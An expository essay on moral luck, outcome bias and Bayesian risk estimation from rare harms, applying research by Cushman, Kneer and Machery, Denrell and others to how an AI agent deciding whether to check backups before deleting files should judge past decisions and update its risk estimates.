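Cushman tested whether people give results the same weight in different moral judgements. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal while her partner holds it. She either expects the heat to burn her partner or doesn't, and either wants this to happen or doesn't. Her partner is either burned or happens to let go in time. Combining these possibilities gives eight versions of the story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame Jenny deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in average ratings was explained by Jenny's belief, her desire and the result.

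| Judgement | What the person believed | What the person wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Results hardly affected how wrong people thought the behaviour was, but they affected blame and punishment considerably. Even for blame, Jenny's beliefs mattered more than twice as much as the outcome. In *Mental states*, a review of later work, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people rely mainly on mental states when they judge how wrong an act is.

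Nagel had suggested that blame for negligence and attempts looks like a person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, so someone with no fault deserves no blame, however bad the result. In Cushman's data, blame looks more like a sum. Harm added to blame largely independently of what Jenny believed and wanted, so people blamed her slightly even for a burn she had neither expected nor wanted.

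In a further experiment, whenever Jenny failed to burn her partner, the partner picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. People assigned Jenny less blame and punishment for trying and failing in this case than they did when nobody got hurt. Cushman proposes that two mental processes compete. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and examine the state of mind behind it. When someone else has caused the harm, the first process leads people to clear Jenny. When there is no harm, only the second process operates, and people condemn her for trying. If this is right, a reviewer who works back from an incident may reach a different verdict from one who starts with the action, even if they have the same facts.

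### Judging both cases together

None of Cushman's participants read both the lucky and unlucky versions of the same story. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, argue that the philosophers' puzzle is about that comparison. In their story, which is close to Nagel's bath example, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son standing beside the tub while they answer the phone for five minutes. Anna returns to find her son drowned, and Beth finds hers standing where she left him.

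When 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers, 89% gave Anna and Beth the same rating for wrongness and 87% did so for blame, but only 64% did so for punishment. The pattern was similar in a larger study about two toymakers, John and Frank, who buy paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and don't test it. John's paint contains lead and three children die, whereas Frank's is clean. Here 83% blamed the two men equally, but only 55% would have punished them equally.

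Results mattered more to people who read only one ending. In another experiment with the bath story, those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he didn't. They also agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the danger, but did not think that she had actually known more than Beth. In the single-ending version of the toymaker story, the result had no significant effect on wrongness or blame once the analysis accounted for these judgements of probability and negligence, but it still had a direct effect on punishment.

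Kneer and Machery attribute the difference in blame to hindsight bias. They accept that it could also be reasonable learning, since the story doesn't state how likely an accident was and a drowning is some evidence that leaving the boy was dangerous. They reply that negligence depends on the probability as it stood when the mother left the room, so learning more about the danger later doesn't make her more negligent. This is right if the later evidence was unavailable to her, but Richards's point still applies to a reader who is unsure how obvious the danger was. *They Should Have Known Better* supports the view that stories about accidents often leave negligence unspecified, so participants make their own assumptions about it, and that researchers have often overestimated the effect of outcomes as a result.

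Hindsight bias can't explain every case of outcome bias, since people in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment rated losing gambles lower even though they knew the odds.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle largely disappears, because few people hold the third claim when they consider both cases. This goes a little too far, because seeing two near-identical stories in a row encourages people to give matching answers, much as Baron and Hershey's students repeated their earlier ratings. The wording may also matter. Cushman pointed out to Kneer and Machery that they had asked how "blameworthy" the mothers were, whereas his own question was how much "blame" they deserved. Results seem to affect people's answers more when the question is about "blame." Still, a claim that loses most of its support when people compare the relevant cases is weak evidence against the control principle. Anyone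 reviewing an agent's decision can apply this by imagining the other outcome before judging it.

### Punishing accidents in order to teach

Many people who think that Anna and Beth are equally blameworthy would still punish Anna more. Martin and Cushman (2016), in *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, suggest that this is because punishment serves to change behaviour. The grant record for this research, copied on Grantome, gives the example of a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. The child meant no harm, but a mild scolding may make the child more careful. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that punishing accidents may teach people when to "watch out".

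If that is the purpose, people should punish an accident less when the person had no chance to act differently. Martin and Cushman tested this with a doctor whose patient has hearing problems. Treatment A gives a 66% chance of full recovery and treatment B only 33%, but the doctor will get a prestigious publication if the patient fails to recover. In one version, the doctor freely chooses A. In the other, the patient turns out to be allergic to a medicine needed for B, so the doctor has to use A. The treatment fails in both versions. Across four similar stories, people rated the punishment deserved at 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 9 when the agent had a choice and 2.43 when the agent had none. The effect was small, but it recurred in three further experiments.

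People thought that a doctor who chose the better treatment had a better moral character than one who was forced to use it, although they would punish the first doctor more. Martin and Cushman argue that outcome bias can't explain this, because a general bias against people who cause harm should have lowered the ratings of character too. Their evidence doesn't rule it out completely, since outcomes did affect ratings of character in a pilot study, though much less than intentions did.

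Games with money show a similar split between punishing people and avoiding them. According to the grant record, people paid to punish someone for a loss caused by an unlucky dice roll, but ignored such accidents when choosing future partners. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports that players gave more weight to others' actual contributions when deciding on fines, and more to their intended contributions when deciding whom to exclude. In Baron and Hershey's card game, students did become more willing to rely on a classmate who had been lucky, but they were judging whether the classmate chose well, whereas the choice of die in the dice game showed whether a partner meant well. Someone deciding whether to keep using an agent has to judge both its intentions and the quality of its choices.

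Martin and Cushman's own experiment poses a problem for using the teaching argument to support rewarding a learner by results. The doctor who chose treatment A had already made the best available choice, so there was no behaviour to correct. If the punishment taught this doctor anything about the choice, it would be to try B next time. The teaching argument could still explain why people have a general habit of punishing accidents, since many accidents come from carelessness, but it doesn't show that the habit teaches well in a particular case.

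Learning from results can work well over many cases if failures are common. Suppose a doctor gives each treatment to one patient and then favours whichever worked. The better treatment would do better 44% of the time and the worse one 11%, with a tie in the rest. After a few dozen patients the doctor would very probably know which treatment is better. The agent that skips the backup check has much less to learn from, because it can easily make 100 deletions without a loss and so without a penalty. The hidden lottery gives the right incentive to an agent that knows the odds, but an agent would learn the odds from it only slowly.

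A child scolded for breaking a plate can work out that the parent wants more care, and won't usually conclude that setting the table is wrong. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm, when penalised, just makes the preceding actions less likely, whether or not they contributed to the accident.

The grant proposal included games of dice and darts to test whether people learn better when punished for the outcome or for their intention. The project's final report describes how people punish, but gives no result on how well the people they punish learn. Cushman was cautious about policy, telling the *Gazette* that it was worth asking whether focusing on intent might be fairer.

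### How people judge machines

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo, Diana Orghian and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines in dozens of scenarios. One group read about a person's action, and another group read the same story with a machine in the person's place. They found that, broadly, people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

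In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, although both had taken the same gamble. Perhaps people assumed that the politician meant well but did not assume this of the algorithm. That would fit Martin and Cushman's finding that people thought better of a doctor who had shown good intentions, even when the treatment failed.

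The participants were Americans who reacted to short invented stories before today's language-model agents existed. People who work with an agent every day, and can read its stated reasons, may treat it more like a colleague. But if the pattern holds, human ratings would correct poorly for luck in training, because users would be too hard on a careful agent that was unlucky and too easy on a careless one whose deletions happened to do no harm.

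### Blame and probability

Kneer and Machery's participants tended to blame someone more when they thought the harm had been more likely, but the two judgements should be kept separate. Suppose Zimmerman is right and the toymakers John and Frank deserve equal blame for not testing their paint. They should still have different beliefs about the supplier, because John has discovered a poisonous batch and Frank has had a clean one. If Moore is right, John deserves more blame than Frank, but this gives John no additional reason to expect lead in the next delivery.

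A bad result can affect blame and risk estimates by different amounts. A drunk driver who kills a child may deserve far more blame than one who gets home, but has learned almost nothing new about the danger of drunk driving, which was well documented before either of them set off. The agent that read a log of a completed backup, deleted the folder and lost a year of someone's work had good grounds for its decision, but it should still become less confident that a completed backup is usable. How much less confident it should become depends on how surprising the loss would have been if its original estimate had been right.

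## How far one outcome should move a risk estimate

The agent that relied on a completed backup and lost a year of someone's work now has to estimate how risky the next such deletion would be. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the probability it gave each possible level of risk before the loss, and the probability of a loss at each level. It then shifts its beliefs towards the levels at which a loss was more probable.

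### Updating from counts

An agent seldom knows a risk exactly. It may think that 1% is about right but accept that the true figure could be 0.3% or 3%. A beta distribution can describe this uncertainty with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that holding a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief is equivalent to having seen *a* harms in *a* + *b* earlier cases. The risk estimate is the average of the distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *n* more runs then produce *r* harms, the new belief is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

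The rule is simple because a beta distribution gives each possible risk *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). A harm has probability *p*, so observing one multiplies the weight by *p*, which raises *a* by one. A harmless run multiplies the weight by 1 − *p*, which raises *b* by one.

For the agent that skips the backup check, a belief of Beta(1, 99) gives the following estimates:

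- before the deletion: 1/100 = 1%
- after one harmless deletion: 1/101 = 0.99%
- after one loss: 2/101 = 1.98%

A loss nearly doubles the agent's risk estimate, from 1% to 1.98%, while a harmless deletion lowers it only to 0.99%. The larger change after a loss is not an overreaction, because the two changes balance once weighted by how likely each outcome is. The agent expects a harmless result 99% of the time and a loss 1% of the time, so its average new estimate is 0.99 × 0.99% + 0.01 × 1.98%, which is still 1%. If the agent expected its estimate to fall on average, it should have lowered it already.

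The size of the change also depends on how much evidence the agent already had. All three beliefs in this table start at 1%.

| Belief before the run | Equivalent number of earlier cases | Estimate after a harmless run | Estimate after a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10 | 0.91% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 1,000 | 0.999% | 1.1% |

The top row is typical of an agent using an unfamiliar tool. Winkler and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, a new contrast dye for X-rays. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so they start with an estimate of 0.15% for the new one. They also suppose a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution that fits both judgements carries only as much information as data from 28 patients. If the first patient had a reaction, it would be rational to raise the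 estimate from 0.15% to 3.6%.

### Comparing two levels of risk

Suppose the risk of an action is either 1% or 10%, and an agent starts with even odds between the two. A harmless run has a probability of 99% if the risk is 1% and 90% if it is 10%, so observing one multiplies the odds of the lower risk by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A harm is ten times as probable at the higher risk, so observing one multiplies the odds of the higher risk by 10. These factors are called likelihood ratios. The agent would be 52% confident in the lower risk after one harmless run, or 91% confident in the higher risk after one harm. It would take about 24 harmless runs to cancel out one harm.

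A success is weak evidence about the risk of a rare harm because the agent would expect to succeed under either estimate, and the evidence gets weaker as the harm gets rarer. The agent deciding about the backup check needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, so it might compare 0.1% with 1%. A loss still favours the higher figure by a factor of 10, but a harmless deletion favours the lower one by a factor of only about 1.009, so cancelling one loss now takes about 254 harmless deletions.

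The same arithmetic limits what developers can learn from safety tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If all 520 answers are harmless, the result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. One harmful answer among the 520 would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

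A set of results that includes a harmful answer can even lower the risk estimate. If the candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average. The harmful answer doubles the odds of the higher rate, but the 519 harmless ones outweigh it. A reviewer who investigates the failure but forgets the harmless answers would raise the risk estimate when it should fall.

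### What a clean record can rule out

Many agents will have no harms to count. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discuss the rule of three for this situation in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Under this rule, if nobody has seen a harm in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/*n*.

If the risk per run is *p*, the probability of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any risk above that limit would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They advise surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a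 disaster of their own.

After 100 unchecked deletions without a loss, the upper limit on the risk is 3%. A true risk of 1% would produce such a record 37% of the time. The agent would need about 1,500 deletions without a loss to lower the limit to the break-even point of 0.2%. If the true risk were 1%, it would destroy someone's work about 15 times in that many deletions. Large tests of AI models have the same difficulty with rarer harms. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would have an 81% chance of giving no harmful answers to 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test suites examined.

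To decide whether a check is worthwhile, the agent should use its best estimate of the risk, which is the average of its beliefs, rather than the upper limit, because the average determines the expected loss. Starting from Beta(1, 99), 100 clean deletions bring the estimate down to 0.5%, so the agent should still check. The estimate reaches 0.2% after 400 clean deletions. With a single loss along the way, it would take 900 deletions in total.

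These figures depend heavily on the starting belief. When 167 patients had received the new contrast dye without a reaction, the rule of three gave an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. Winkler and colleagues' starting belief gave an estimate of 0.022%. Several standard starting beliefs meant to express ignorance gave upper limits from nearly zero to 1.8% for the same patients. With no harms in the data, much of the answer comes from what someone assumed beforehand, so it is better to state the assumption than to use a formula that leaves it unstated.

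Using the upper limit out of caution can also make a risk look too small. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at up to 0.023%, which would mean a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. Because the upper limit exaggerates the risk of a false alarm, it makes the disorder look less likely than it was.

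*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. For example, if a deletion could go wrong in three ways and none has happened in 100 runs, adding three limits of 3% gives 9%. But the same 100 runs contained no harm of any kind, so the upper limit on the total risk is also about 3%.

The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and that every loss is detected. Suppose all 100 folders depend on one backup job, which has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The agent would then complete all 100 deletions without a loss 99% of the time, compared with 37% if each folder had an independent 1% risk, so the whole record would amount to little more than one observation. Partial dependence also reduces the information in a record. By a standard correction that Kaur describes, 100 runs in groups of 25, with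 a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 29 independent runs.

A hidden common cause can make a sequence of events much more likely than it appears. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. If an agent passes each of two steps 10% of the time and the steps are independent, it passes both 1% of the time. If one hidden condition decides both steps, it passes both 10% of the time.

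Even when attempts are independent, the same record of failures can support very different claims. In one of their examples, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure in a real attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

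These calculations concern harms that someone thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead estimates the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. On 5,001 recorded agent sessions, its method gave a tighter upper limit on that chance than two standard alternatives did, and the limit stays valid however often a tester checks it.

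### When an outcome deserves more weight

An outcome can also be evidence about a decision that the judge knows little about. Hershey and Baron returned to this point in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (1992). According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research that showed people judging by outcomes but did not establish that this was a bias. Lipshitz replied that their argument was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An example would be reasoning that a decision was probably bad because it ended badly and bad decisions tend to end badly.

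Whether that reasoning works depends partly on how common unchecked deletions are. Suppose a reviewer can't see an agent's trajectory, and losses follow 1% of unchecked deletions and 0.1% of checked ones, since even a checked backup may prove unusable. A loss then multiplies the odds that the agent skipped the check by 10. If half of all deletions are unchecked, about 91% of losses come from unchecked deletions, and the reviewer can reasonably suspect the agent of carelessness. But if only 5% are unchecked, they account for just 34% of losses, and most losses come from careful agents because they make far more of the deletions.

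If the trajectory shows whether the agent checked, the loss adds no evidence on that question. Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive the judge about what they knew. A reviewer who distrusts an agent's written reasoning therefore has some reason to give more weight to its results. An agent reviewing its own complete trajectory has less reason to do so, because it can see what it knew.

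Courts disagree about such inferences. *Hindsight Evidence* (2016), a law review article, discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a jury had to decide whether a police officer had acted reasonably in killing a driver. Most of the appeals court judges held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer didn't know this at the time. Several others thought it could help the jury. Both views have merit. The fact can't change what the officer knew, but if what the officer saw is disputed, an unarmed driver may be less likely to have moved as though reaching for a gun. However, jurors who hear the fact for that purpose may also use it to decide that the officer should have known the driver was unarmed.

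An outcome also deserves more weight in a risk estimate when the agent had little evidence to begin with, as the table of beliefs showed. The same is true when the world may have changed since the agent gathered its evidence, even if it had plenty.

### A broken tool or a chance failure

Suppose an agent uses a file-copying tool that failed in 30 of its last 3,000 runs. The tool has just failed again, and the agent could switch to another tool that fails 3% of the time.

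If the agent knows that the failures come from independent, random network faults and that the 1% rate is accurate, the risk on the next run is still 1%. The failure gives it no reason to switch, and switching would triple the risk. Even if the agent treats the rate as uncertain and adds the failure to its count, its estimate rises only to 1.03% (31 failures in 3,001 runs).

Now suppose the tool received an update overnight, and one in 200 such updates breaks it, making it fail 90% of the time. Before the run, the probability of a failure was about 1.45%, with 0.45 percentage points from a broken tool (0.5% × 90%) and about 1 point from ordinary faults (99.5% × 1%). After the failure, the chance that the tool is broken is 0.45/1.45, or about 31%. The risk on the next run is about 29%, so the agent should switch, or at least test the tool before relying on it.

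Trying the tool once more on an unimportant file would resolve most of the uncertainty about whether it is broken. If it failed again, the chance that it was broken would rise to about 98%, and if it worked, the chance would fall to about 4%.

The simple count goes wrong here because it assumes that the risk has stayed the same. The 3,000 earlier runs are good evidence about the old version of the tool but much weaker evidence about the new one. The failure alone doesn't show which situation the agent is in, so the agent needs other information, such as an error message, a version number or a report of a network fault. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the models that kept using the more reliable tool after one failure were right to do so if nothing suggested that the tool had changed.

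### The last decision and the next one

Baron and Hershey's card experiment shows how an outcome can change the next decision but not the rating of the last one. Someone with no idea what is in the mystery deck might treat every proportion of red cards as equally likely, which gives a 1/2 chance of drawing red, the same as for the ordinary deck. Drawing a black card from the mystery deck would lower its chance of red to 1/3, so the classmate should switch to the ordinary deck.

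Yet starting with the mystery deck was a good choice, and the black card doesn't change that. It was better than starting with the ordinary deck, because a first card from the mystery deck helps the classmate choose which deck to draw from next. Only a few students noticed this advantage. Many criticised the classmate for choosing the mystery deck, especially when they had read that the classmate lost.

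A rating of the last decision depends on the risk estimate the agent could justify before acting, while the next decision depends on the estimate updated with the result. The agent with the backup log put the risk at 0.1%, below the break-even point of 0.2%, so it was right to delete without a further check. If that estimate carried as much evidence as 100 earlier cases, the loss raises it to about 1.1%, and the agent should check next time. If it carried as much evidence as 10,000 cases, the loss raises it only to 0.11%, and the agent should continue to delete without a further check.

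The loss may also prompt someone to reread the log and find an error message that the agent overlooked. The agent's rating should then fall, because it could have read the message before the deletion, and the rating should fall just as far if the backup turned out to be fine.

### How language models weigh evidence

A language model may not revise its estimates this way. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and compared their predictions with those of the beta rule. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. All seven came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

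A model can also make a correct prediction but misjudge how far a new outcome should move it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* that someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias should put the chance of heads at 50% both after one head in two tosses and after twenty in forty. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60% but the second only to 51%. They measured how much evidence a model treats its estimate as resting on by giving it new flips and observing how far the estimate moved.

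Models were shown 64 coin flips either as a full list or as totals of heads and tails, which should make no difference. Nine open-weight models gave the list as much weight as 20 to 53 flips should get, and the totals as much as 9 to 151 should get. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote out the counts, they gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms about the right weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

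The experiments used coins with heads rates of 25% to 75%, so they don't show how well the models handle a 1% risk. They are still relevant to what an agent should keep in memory. A note that unchecked deletions cause a loss about 1% of the time doesn't show whether that rate comes from one loss in 100 deletions or 100 in 10,000. The next loss should raise the first estimate much more than the second. Recording the counts solves this problem, but Li and colleagues warn that it does so only if the model also uses the counts in its calculation.

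## Why experience misrepresents rare harms

An agent can update correctly on every outcome it has seen and still be badly wrong about a risk, because those outcomes may not be representative. If it gives up on an action after early bad luck, it misses the successes that would have followed and tends to become too cautious. It becomes too bold if it has acted too few times to see a rare harm, or if the harm destroyed the records of the worst runs.

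### Giving up after bad luck

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They suggested that people and organisations often look averse to risk because anyone who repeats what worked and avoids what failed collects a lopsided set of experiences. The usual explanation is a dislike of risk.

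Take a risky option that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a safe option that always pays 0. On average they are worth the same. A thousand agents try the risky option, and each keeps choosing it until its average payoff falls below zero. About 500 lose on the first try and switch to the safe option, believing that the risky one is worth −1. They never find out otherwise, because the safe option tells them nothing about the risky one. The other 500 try again. Half of them win and now have an average of +1, and the other half lose and have an average of 0. Across all the agents, the average estimate is then:

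(0.5 × −1) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) = −0.25

The option's true value is 0. Agents that overrate it keep trying it and correct their estimates, but agents that underrate it stop. After 100 rounds, only about 8% would still choose it.

These agents lose nothing by giving up the risky option, since the safe one is just as good. If a win gave +2 instead, the risky option would average 0.5 per round, but half of the agents would still give it up after one try.

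A learner can keep too low an opinion of an option without giving it up entirely. In Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, learners try an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the later tries average zero, a starting average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 over the twelve tries, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 over the three. For an option truly worth zero, about 59% of learners end with a negative average. A firm that hires two weak graduates from one university, and then hires fewer people from there, could keep its low opinion of that university's graduates for the same reason.

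Denrell also simulated Bayesian learners, who did better. They knew that options were equally likely to be good or bad, and their estimates were right on average. Yet between 53% and 58% of them, depending on how noisy the payoffs were, ended up believing that their option was bad. These pessimists had seen less evidence and held milder views, so a smaller number of more confident optimists balanced them out.

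An agent trying an unfamiliar tool could easily get stuck like this. If it starts with a belief of Beta(0.1, 9.9), one failure raises its risk estimate from 1% to 10%. It then needs 99 harmless runs to bring the estimate back to 1%, and it gets none of them if it abandons the tool. The agent that skips the backup check can avoid this problem if it responds to a loss by starting to check. Each check shows whether a backup existed, so the agent keeps learning how dangerous it would have been to skip. If it stopped deleting folders, it would learn nothing more.

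The bias disappears if the learner fixes the number of tries in advance. A developer could therefore make an agent use the tool 100 times on copies of files, whatever the early results. This wastes effort when the tool is plainly bad, and as Denrell points out, avoiding that waste is the reason for adjusting to early results. The copies also have to resemble the real system, and some harms won't show up in them, such as a user looking for a deleted file three weeks later. But running these tries on real folders would be much worse, since 100 tries at a 1% risk would destroy someone's work about once on average.

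### Too few tries to meet the harm

If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, about 90% of agents that try it ten times will see no harm (0.99^10). Most of the others will see one harm, an observed rate of 10%. The expected average of these rates is 1%, but no single agent can observe a rate of 1% in ten tries. After ten harmless tries the action looks perfectly safe, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, those tries rule out only harm rates above about 26% (at 95% confidence).

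*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested how people choose in this position by giving 100 students choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press drew a payoff from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

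In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

The students who pressed buttons made a median of only 15 presses per problem, or about seven for each button, and 78% of them met the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had met the loss less often than expected chose the gamble, while only 6 of the other 13 did. The students also seem to have relied more on the outcomes they saw last. The second half of their presses predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%.

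Reading the odds didn't always help. In one problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble was worth slightly more on average, but only 36% of those who read the odds took it, compared with 88% of those who pressed buttons. People who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight, so a warning with an accurate percentage could make a reader too cautious.

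Critics have questioned whether people misjudge rare events in such experiments. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the result, since people can hardly give proper weight to something they haven't seen. That explanation fits the 12 students above. More data would correct a sampling error, but not a habit of neglecting rare events that people have seen.

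An experiment with longer records suggests that people can favour a gamble with rare, large losses even after seeing several of those losses. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose repeatedly between two options for 100 rounds. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the gamble gave +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1. After each round the players saw the results of both options, so nobody could miss a loss by avoiding the gamble, which rules out the hot stove effect. People chose the gamble 71% of the time. They still favoured it in the last 20 rounds, by which point it had produced about eight large losses on average. The gamble lost only 0.1 points a round on average, but small samples can't fully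 explain why people preferred it.

The models made the same mistake more often, choosing the gamble between 74% and 90% of the time, but for a different reason. They mostly picked whichever option had done better in the previous round. Straight after a large loss they avoided the gamble, but one round later they chose it about as often as before. Most of their choices followed the latest result even when every prompt contained the full history, from which a model could have worked out the averages.

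People who had just taken the gamble and lost were more likely to drop it, but those who had played safe and watched it lose became more likely to try it. People were least put off by a loss three rounds after it happened and most put off 12 to 15 rounds after, as if they thought another was due. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were searching for patterns in a random sequence.

A file-deleting agent with the models' habit would check for a backup once after a loss, then go back to skipping the check. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones choose better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people, giving them either the odds of each gamble or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option with the higher expected value in both formats. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 changed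 their choices considerably when given a list instead of the odds. Ge and colleagues compared pairs of related open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably explains the difference. However, the models in this study read a list of past payoffs instead of learning the payoffs from their own choices.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested models that chose for themselves among four decks of cards, which gave rewards and occasional penalties. The models learned to pick the better decks faster than people did and kept to them more consistently. Four-deck tasks are well known in psychology, so the models may have had some idea of what to look for.

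Better arithmetic doesn't solve the sampling problem. If a harm occurs in 1% of runs, a list of 20 past runs has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, and a model that perfectly averages a list with no examples will estimate the risk as zero.

Pooling the records of many agents helps. A hundred agents with ten runs each have 1,000 runs, which should contain about ten harms and will almost certainly contain at least one. Hertwig and colleagues give a medical example, the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, which causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor who vaccinates 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never seeing this side effect, so the risk shows up only in national records. Reports of near misses can also add data.

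The pool should contain the agents' runs rather than their conclusions. In the example with payoffs of +1 and −1, the agents' estimates averaged −0.25 after the second round, but the 1,500 payoffs behind those estimates averaged about zero. Pooling the payoffs corrects for the agents that quit early, because an agent that tried the option once then gets half the weight of an agent that tried it twice.

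Pooling runs means collecting the uneventful ones as well as the harmful ones, and the logs may contain users' private data. The runs also have to be comparable. If a fifth of companies have unreliable backups and a 5% risk of data loss, and the rest have no risk, the pooled estimate is 1%, which is wrong for every company.

### When the harm destroys the record

A log kept on the same volume as PocketOS's data would have been lost along with the backups. Suppose agents make 1,000 deletions, each with a 1% risk of harm, and nine of the ten harmful ones also erase the agent's log. A reviewer who reads the 991 surviving logs finds one harm, a rate of about 0.1%. That is below the break-even point of 0.2%, so the reviewer would let agents skip the backup check, even though the true risk is five times the break-even point.

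*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this reasoning to catastrophes that could end humanity. Its example is a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, where humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 50 survive one. Survivors therefore find a past eruption in only 50 of 550 worlds, or about 9%, while the true probability is 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and an event that nobody could survive would never appear in anyone's past. The "anthropic shadow" is the range of disasters too severe or too recent for any observer to find in their own history.

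Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that this leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is also a sign that eruptions are rare. Suppose that a million worlds have a 1/2 chance of an eruption in each period and another million have a 1/11 chance. Every world has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After 20 periods, about six of the high-risk worlds and 181,000 of the low-risk ones are left. People in the six high-risk worlds would typically find about two past eruptions, so their record does understate the risk, as Ćirković and colleagues say. But about 2,800 of the surviving low-risk worlds also have exactly two past eruptions. Someone who finds two in 20 periods should therefore conclude that the risk is probably 1/11, which is close to the observed rate.

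Once an observer has counted the eruptions, the probability of surviving them all is 0.1 raised to the power of that count, whatever the chance of an eruption was, so survival gives no further evidence about that chance. Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from the fact that they exist, and Thomas accepts that a full analysis depends on contested choices about this. Still, the objection seems right for anyone who knows how long the record is and has counted the eruptions in it.

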